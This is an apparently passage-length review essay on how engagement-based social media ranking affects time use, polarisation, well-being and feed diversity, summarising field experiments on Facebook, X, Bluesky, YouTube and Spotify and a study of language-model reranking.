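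These results fit the two-selves model, with the complication that people felt less well off even though they enjoyed the tempting items more. A survey asking whether they had enjoyed an item would have favoured the first recommender, while one asking whether it had been a good use of their time would have favoured the second. People were also less willing to return to the first recommender, which suggests that a company could lose customers by catering to their impulses, although people who say they won't come back may still do so.

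### Paying to be restricted

Most of this evidence depends on what people say, which defenders of ranking by behaviour distrust because people give up nothing by answering. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether people would act to restrict their own use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

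The researchers let a random group set a daily time limit for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and people usually could not override it immediately. The researchers encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, but offered no reward for doing so. Even so, 78 per cent set limits low enough to restrict them and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. Use of the six kinds of app fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

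This is unlikely to be just people giving the respectable answer, because they paid to stop themselves from doing something they could have stopped doing for free. That makes sense only if they expected to give in. Defenders of ranking by behaviour usually infer preferences from what people do, and by that standard paying to stop is also a revealed preference, though it conflicts with the one the same people reveal when they pick up their phones.

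In a second experiment, which measured habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less for a while also made people want them less. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

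Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but overuse today also increases the desire to use the apps tomorrow. Including this effect, they estimate that poor self-control adds 48 minutes a day in the long run, or 31 per cent of use. By comparison, unwanted items make up about 9 per cent of a session on the invented salad feed and 64 per cent on the chips feed. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to cost, but most of the alternatives they tried gave a larger figure.

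People also differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that poor self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. A company would therefore be wrong about many people if it assumed that everyone regretted their viewing, or that everyone wanted it.

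The participants volunteered after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic and before short videos spread across most platforms, so the figure today could be quite different.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment didn't compare ways of ranking. It shows that people spend longer on these apps than they would like, but they might also overuse a reverse-chronological feed, and web browsers have no single feed. The results don't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from engagement-based ranking and how much from boredom, notifications or messages from friends.

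People who overuse an app may still be better off with it, since they can regret a third of their time there and value the rest highly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates of users' gains from individual platforms that range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

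Those gains come from whole platforms, including the friends on them, so they don't show what the ranking contributes. Some evidence suggests that personalised ranking benefits people. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Donnelly and colleagues found in a large field experiment that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, though some gained much more than others. For entertainment, the benefit is harder to establish. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds, but makes no precise claim about whether viewers are better off, because that depends on why they watch more, and there is more than one possible reason.

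## Do engagement-ranked feeds change opinions and well-being?

A feed can take up more of someone's time than they would like without changing their politics or mood. To test for such changes, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and surveyed them days or months later. Some experiments replace a platform's whole ranking, usually with a reverse-chronological feed, so they test engagement-based ranking itself. Others keep the ranking but move, add or hide particular kinds of post, such as insults or political attacks, so they test the content. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

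Most of the political experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer", from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The academics worked with Meta's researchers, but Meta could reject their questions only on legal, privacy or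 practical grounds and could not censor the findings.

With the new feeds, people spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

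The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD, so this switch is very unlikely to have had more than a tiny average effect. But it changed several things at once, and the extra untrustworthy posts may have offset the drop in uncivil ones. Two related experiments on Facebook didn't affect polarisation either. One removed reshared posts, and the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed people less from sources that shared their politics. Removing reshared posts left people knowing less about the news, probably because more of those posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

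In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Tweets chosen by engagement ranking left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than the newest tweets did. These reactions could easily fade before a survey taken weeks later. Milli and colleagues also point out that the 2020 study could not capture how ranking affects what people write, which in turn affects what appears even in a reverse-chronological feed.

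### Switching X's ranking on

The 2020 study could only test the effect of removing a ranking that people were already used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of adding one. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, recorded which feed each person was already using, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed.

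Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 1,206 on the reverse-chronological one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
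| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. That column is based on just 1,206 people, so the margins of error are wide. The true shift towards Republican priorities could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

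Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, party loyalty or well-being. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too settled to change in a few weeks, while opinions about current events change more easily. Opinions seem to have changed among Republicans and independents but hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

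### Why switching off may undo nothing

Gauthier and colleagues had some participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in the reverse-chronological feeds but 11.3 per cent of those in the ranked feeds. The share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. The share of conservative posts rose more, from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, than the share of liberal posts, which rose from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent.

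People then followed some of the accounts they had discovered, especially conservative activists. This also changed their reverse-chronological feeds, which consist of posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks with the ranking on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

Suppose that X's ranking introduces someone to a conservative activist in 2021, and they follow the account. Two years later, a researcher moves them to the reverse-chronological feed for seven weeks. They still see the activist's posts because they follow the account, their opinions stay the same, and the researcher records no effect. The ranking may still have helped to form those opinions, since removing it may not undo its earlier influence.

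The 2020 result shows that removing Facebook's and Instagram's rankings for three months didn't change people's attitudes, which matters to anyone who hopes that a reverse-chronological feed will reduce polarisation. It doesn't show whether the rankings had influenced anyone's politics before then. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effect of switching the ranking on still needs to be tested on other platforms, and X is unusually political.

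The two columns may also differ because different kinds of people were in them. People had to actively choose the reverse-chronological feed, and those who did were older, more educated and heavier users of X. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but the groups could still differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much people like to control what they see. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least for policy priorities. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an effect of between about −1 and +3 points for switching the algorithm off, so a full reversal of the 4.7-point shift is improbable.

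The experiment tested X's whole ranking system, which includes much more than predicted engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so engagement clearly mattered, but we can't tell from the study whether it also caused the tilt towards conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend partly on a platform owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. X has changed its ranking a great deal since 2023, so the size and even the direction of the effect could be different now.

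### An engagement feed built for the experiment

Researchers can isolate the effect of engagement ranking by building their own feeds. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University did this on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders design feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how the team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users, mainly by demoting people who post constantly.

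Compared with the reverse-chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3 per cent for political posts alone after the election. People with the engagement feed also came to overestimate how hostile the users in their network were to the other party.

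Kellogg Insight reports that people who saw more toxic posts also underestimated how much their network tolerated such posts. The researchers had expected them to think that others accepted the abuse. Brady attributes the underestimate to the angry replies that toxic posts usually attract, which make disapproval look more common.

However, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Few participants interacted with toxic or outraged posts, whichever feed they had. Brady concludes that over two months, engagement ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do.

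The feed that demoted extreme users reduced toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement feed, and after the election people said they enjoyed Bluesky more with it. This counts somewhat against the view that engagement ranking gives people what they like. But Bluesky's users lean left, and a ranker built by academics lacks the quality scores and years of adjustment of a commercial feed. The study is therefore a better test of engagement ranking in general than of Facebook's or X's version.

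### Moving hostile political posts

Experiments on particular content have found changes in affective polarisation that the experiments on whole rankings did not. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked people's X feeds without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people saw.

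The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. For some, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent compared with a control group. For others, it added hostile posts that fitted their own politics, which raised the number by 23 per cent.

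People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The margins of error are nearly as large as the effects, so the true warming could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

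It is also odd that a 23 per cent increase had about the same effect as a 91 per cent cut. The inserted posts may have been especially provocative because they came from the reader's own side, or one of the estimates may be off by chance.

The extension also showed short surveys in the feed. In these, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points. Neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment, so the effect on mood seems to have been brief.

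None of this directly tests engagement ranking. Both control groups used X's normal feed, and the experiment doesn't show that engagement ranking put the hostile posts there. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Piccardi and colleagues argue that X probably amplifies hostile posts anyway, because political posts in general get more engagement than non-political ones, and a third of the political posts people saw were hostile.

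### Five alternative rankings for six months

The experiment on X lasted only a week. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from autumn 2024 to February 2025. The team chose three of its five rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of its own. All five used language models to find posts that might improve relations between the parties.

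- Uprank Bridging raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also lowered insults and outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.
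- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

The sample was 9,386 people. On average across the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other side but cooler towards their own. The largest reductions came from Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD), though the experiment wasn't large enough to show that these two were better than the others.

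People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X was different. The result suggests that X's own ranking was not holding people's attention as well as it could have.

People also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and political news is often unpleasant. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did not significantly worsen people's experiences, so it looks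 like the better of the two options that reduced polarisation most.

The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although dropout rates were about the same under every ranking. Stray and colleagues found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had planned to test. They found none on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

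### How large the political effects are

| | What changed | What it tests | Main political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by newest first | Facebook's and Instagram's whole ranking | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Newest first replaced by ranked feed | X's whole ranking | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, polarisation unchanged |
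| Northwestern University | Engagement feed compared with newest first | Engagement ranking | Others seemed more hostile to the opposing party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | Content | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Content | Polarisation 0.027 SD lower |

These polarisation results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.027 SD effect that Stray and colleagues found is slightly smaller than the smallest effect the 2020 experiment could reliably detect, so one study could find an effect and the other miss it even if the true effects were similar. The interventions also differed. Showing the newest posts first removed some uncivil content but added political content, while the later experiments selected posts by their likely effect on how people see the other side.

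Both teams that changed the content compare their results with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, Piccardi and colleagues reversed about three years of polarisation in a week, and Stray and colleagues reversed about two and a half years in several months. The comparison makes small effects seem large, since a person who rated the other party at 30 degrees would now rate it at about 32. Neither experiment tested whether the effects would last once the feed returned to normal.

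According to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, other attempts to reduce polarisation, such as having people read or watch something, shift the feeling thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these are single sessions whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely and apply it to all its users.

Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If everyone's feed changed, less polarised people might share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These are good reasons to think experiments on scattered individuals understate the influence of ranking, but such experiments can't show by how much. Polarisation in the United States has been rising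 for about four decades, since long before Facebook existed, so ranking can't be the whole explanation.

The shifts in opinion among X users are larger and perhaps more important. If 100 people like those in the study switched on the ranked feed, five or six more would come to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable. That is a large shift for seven weeks of ordinary use, even if their feelings about the two parties stayed the same.

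### Hiding toxic posts

Toxic posts are a plausible cause of any harm that feeds do to people's moods, and two experiments hid them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), 742 people installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For about half of them, chosen at random, the extension spent six weeks hiding any post or comment that a classifier estimated at least 30 per cent of people would call toxic. This removed 7 per cent of what they would have seen.

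They used the platforms less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD and time on Facebook by 9.2 per cent, or 1.3 minutes a day. They saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements on Facebook and spent more time on sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. Their posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. This supports the idea that people copy the tone of what they read, and suggests that a platform-wide filter would have a larger effect than one that only a few people use.

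The drop in engagement gives platforms a reason to tolerate some toxicity, but it doesn't show that users enjoy it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe someone who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist opening the comments. In a separate online study of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. They also seemed to want more money to read other posts like a hateful one, but not to read posts that only contained swearing.

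The second experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), found that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. It followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer, some during the 2024 election campaign and others in the summer of 2025. After six weeks with toxic posts hidden, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on a standard screening test was 12 percentage points higher.

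Part of the control group had the extension hide a similar number of posts at random, and their mental health didn't change, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic posts rather than gaps in the feed. The largest change was in loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think this is because toxic posts often come from people the user knows or sides with. Hiding a relative's rude post about the government, for example, also hides news of that relative. Consistent with this, symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users, and hardly at all among people who mostly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics more than on personal ties.

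This result is surprising, the sample was fairly small, and more than half of the 1,394 people enrolled were missing from the main analysis. Participants dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter, which makes bias less likely but doesn't make the estimate more precise. Stray and colleagues found no overall change in well-being, but they used a different questionnaire, and their rankings mostly moved or replaced posts instead of hiding everything toxic.

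The finding could be consistent with evidence that leaving a platform slightly improves well-being. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook before an election, and their well-being rose by 0.09 SD in 2018 and about 0.06 SD in 2020. Someone who leaves Facebook also escapes unflattering comparisons with other people's lives, and may see friends in person instead. Someone who uses the filter sees fewer of the posts it targets, but still sees everyone else's holidays.

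The two toxicity experiments together support the case for ranking by behaviour better than either does alone. People used the platforms less when a filter hid toxic posts, and in the later experiment they also felt worse, so the lower engagement may have reflected a real loss. However, they seem to have lost contact with other people, rather than anything they valued in the abuse itself. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or filter posts from friends less strictly than those from influencers and institutions.

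## Do personalised feeds narrow what people see?

In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, described a virtual newspaper called the "Daily Me" that software would put together for a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later worried that people who read only what suits them would hear only from those who already agree with them.

A reader of the Daily Me would know that software had tailored it. Around 2010, the activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for a less visible version, in which a website guesses from someone's past clicks what they want to see and leaves out the rest. Pariser asked several friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results featured the revolution prominently, while another's had no links to it. When the journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people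 with different politics to run similar searches, their results hardly differed. Both tests were far too small to settle whether personalisation narrows what people see.

Arguments about filter bubbles often run three claims together.

1. People with personalised feeds see a narrower range of things than they otherwise would.
2. The algorithm causes this narrowing, rather than the user's own choices.
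3. The narrowing changes what people believe.

A filter bubble exists if the first two claims are true. Most of the political worry depends on the claim about beliefs, which could be false even if filter bubbles are common.

### How an accurate model can narrow a feed

Suppose someone wants 60 per cent politics and 40 per cent sport, and a recommender has modelled this preference exactly. It gives each political item a 60 per cent chance of being wanted and each sports item a 40 per cent chance. If it fills ten slots with the items most likely to be wanted, the person gets ten political items and no sport.

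If a person's interests are 60% politics and 40% sport, a recommender that judges each item separately will fill a ten-item feed with politics, because politics is the better guess every time. The feed is narrow even though the predictions are all correct. A calibrated list matches the proportions of the person's interests, so it would have six political items and four about sport.

On average, the calibrated list should contain 5.2 items the person wants, compared with 6 for the all-politics list. But if the person is in the mood for only one subject on any given evening, the all-politics list has nothing for them on 40 per cent of evenings, while the calibrated list always has something.

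A designer can also choose a compromise by subtracting a penalty for straying from the right proportions. If k is the number of political items, the recommender could pick the k that maximises

0.6k + 0.4(10 − k) − c(k − 6)²

where the first two terms give the expected number of matches and c sets the size of the penalty. At c = 0.05 the best list has eight political items and two about sport. Raising c above 0.2 gives six and four, and lowering it below about 0.03 gives ten and none.

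Few feeds would become completely one-sided, because real items vary more than those in this example, and an excellent football story can beat a dull political one. But a more accurate model of someone's interests doesn't remove the problem, because the model in the example was already perfect.

### When a feed learns from itself

Calibration can also fail if a company works out someone's interests from their clicks. Suppose the same person clicks on 60 per cent of the political items they see and 40 per cent of the sports items. A list of six political items and four sports items will get an average of 3.6 political clicks and 1.6 sports clicks, so politics makes up 69 per cent of the clicks. If the company matches each new list to the previous round of clicks, politics' share of clicks rises to 77 per cent, then 84 per cent, then 88 per cent.

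The person's interests haven't changed. The company has counted their preference for politics twice, once in deciding what to show and again in counting the clicks. It could avoid this by dividing the clicks on each subject by the number of items shown on that subject, which gives 60 and 40 per cent every time. However, this works only while the feed contains some sport. Once it contains none, the company can learn about the person's interest in sport again only by showing items it expects to get fewer clicks.

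*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulated this kind of loop using 40,000 news articles labelled for their politics, and reports that calibration slowed the polarisation of what simulated readers saw but did not stop it. A simulation can show that such a loop is possible, but the loop's speed in the simulation depends on how the researchers assume people behave.

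### Podcasts and music on Spotify

The clearest evidence that personalisation itself can narrow what people consume comes from a Spotify experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020). The experiment randomly assigned users to two groups. One group got podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to, and the other got podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics. Both kinds of recommendation were meant only to get people to listen to more podcasts.

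Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. It also made each person's listening less varied and reduced the overlap between different people's listening. Because the groups were random, this is evidence that exposure narrows and that the algorithm causes the narrowing. It doesn't show that listeners were worse off, since someone who finds a gardening podcast they love may happily play little else. But Holtz cites work by Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) as evidence that less varied listening can make users more likely to leave, so Spotify might eventually lose some of the extra streams.

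Other research on Spotify seems to suggest the opposite. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who took up Spotify listened to a wider range of music. Their listening also became less like other people's, after accounting for that wider range. Both changes fit the idea that streaming lets people follow their own tastes.

These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Joining Spotify gives someone a huge catalogue they didn't have before, while personalisation steers them within that catalogue. Whether a feed narrows what people see therefore depends on what they would have used instead. Early studies of other services found small effects or none. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes one that found a film recommender showed people slightly narrower content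 over time, and another that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble in Google News.

### YouTube's recommendations and its viewers' choices

Podcasts have little to do with the political isolation that Pariser feared. The most thorough research on political content is about YouTube, where researchers use automated accounts, often called sock puppets, to see what the site recommends.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 of these accounts. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos.

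The top video on the homepage was left or very left for 77 per cent of the very-left accounts, and right or very right for 82 per cent of the very-right ones. Across the first eight videos, the figures fell to 57 and 69 per cent. About 16 per cent of the top recommendations to very-left accounts still leaned right, and about 8 per cent of those to very-right accounts leaned left.

The recommendations showed little sign of a "rabbit hole", in which each suggestion is more extreme than the last. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average position of the like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts, and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. Videos from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never made up more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations, though almost a third of the accounts were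 recommended at least one.

Some earlier research was more reassuring. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's analysis of about 800 political channels, which found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral content over radical content. But Haroon and colleagues point out that the accounts in that analysis had no viewing history, so YouTube could not personalise their recommendations.

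The 100,000 accounts show that YouTube adapts to a political history, but not whether it narrows anyone's viewing, because a person with the same history might have chosen even more one-sided videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared YouTube's recommendations with people's own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of whom watched a good deal of far-right news, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. Of the other three, one followed the top suggestion beside each video, one a random suggestion from the same list and one a random video from the homepage.

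The accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions ended up watching less partisan content than the real people did. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long far-right history.

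The two studies can both be right. Suppose someone would choose conservative videos 90 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the videos YouTube recommends to them are conservative. An audit would show that the recommendations are heavily conservative, while a comparison with the person's own choices would show that the recommendations are more varied than those choices. That person isn't in a filter bubble, even though most of what they see agrees with their views.

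However, the choices that Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat as the person's own may partly reflect what YouTube recommended in earlier years. Similarly, people in the experiment on X's feed followed accounts they had discovered through the ranking. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how partisan the videos were on average, so they could have missed a feed that was moderate but repetitive. YouTube changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so their results can't show what it did before then.

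### Do one-sided feeds change beliefs?

To test how a feed affects beliefs, researchers have to change how one-sided it is and then ask people what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube.

In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations. Half the participants, chosen at random, were offered two videos on each side of the issue. The rest were offered three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed. Participants watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average.

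The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer liberal videos. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. Users' preferences also mattered. In every group, liberals and conservatives picked 4 to 5 points more videos from their own side than they would have by choosing at random.

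Participants' opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Only two groups changed significantly, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations shifted conservatives 0.03 towards the conservative end of the scale, and shifted moderates whose first video was conservative 0.05 in the same direction. The fourth experiment imitated a rabbit hole by showing some people increasingly extreme videos. These had no detectable effect compared with videos that stayed equally extreme.

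Twenty-three minutes is longer than most laboratory studies of persuasion last, but much shorter than years of daily viewing. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also studied only two well-known issues, and people might be easier to persuade about something they had never considered.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the three-month experiment in 2020 that showed Facebook users less from sources that shared their politics. The experiment found no effect on polarisation, and the paper's data on what all active American adults saw on Facebook help to explain why. The median user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7 per cent from the other side. But only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters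 from their own side, and politics and news each made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw. Much of the content from like-minded sources was therefore presumably not political.

For the experiment, Facebook demoted everything from like-minded sources in the feeds of a random group among 23,377 users.

| Share of what people saw | Normal feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
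| From their own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear side than from the other side. People partly offset the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of the posts from the other side. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

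This is good evidence that making feeds less one-sided for a few months does little to change beliefs. Making them more one-sided might have a larger effect, but the researchers avoided that for ethical reasons. The experiment also doesn't show why feeds were so one-sided. People's friends tend to share their politics. According to Liu and colleagues, the related experiments from 2020 suggest that Facebook's ranking explains some, but not most, of the like-minded content people see.

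### Would ranking by preferences narrow feeds more?

A recommender that models people's preferences more accurately might isolate them politically, even if engagement-based ranking hasn't done so for most people. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models summaries of ten videos that a real person had watched and prompted the models to re-rank YouTube's 30 suggestions to suit that person. The main analysis covered people whose recent viewing leaned right.

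In YouTube's own order, a video that matched the person's politics had a 50 per cent chance of ranking above one that didn't. The language models raised this to between 59 and 71 per cent, and their first ten videos covered a narrower range of political positions. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

Nobody had asked the models to favour one side. In a further test where all the videos were about the same issue, such as immigration, the models still ranked those that matched the viewer's politics higher. A model told to find what suits someone may treat an interest in immigration as an interest in one view of it. But no one viewed the re-ranked lists, so the study can't show whether people would have wanted them. The models also worked from viewing histories, and people might ask for something different from what they have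 watched.

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see similar tweets, scored their answers (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and built each person a new feed from their ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but attacks on the other side were about as common.

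Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Those tweets made up 16 per cent of the political tweets people saw under Twitter's engagement-based ranking, compared with 11 per cent when they saw the newest tweets. So the feed that people asked for was more pleasant but probably more one-sided.

The audit of Facebook found the opposite for race, where people's stated preferences were less biased towards their own group than the ranking was. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be a considered preference as well as a reflex. If so, a system that serves people's reflective preferences could narrow the range of political views they see, even if it made their circle of friends more racially diverse.

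An experiment on Facebook suggests a more hopeful possibility. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, recruited more than 3,000 American users and showed some of them a simple page for choosing news sources. The page listed up to 12 outlets they already followed and 12 they didn't, which came from across the political spectrum and had at least medium reliability. Users could follow or unfollow an outlet on their real account with one click.

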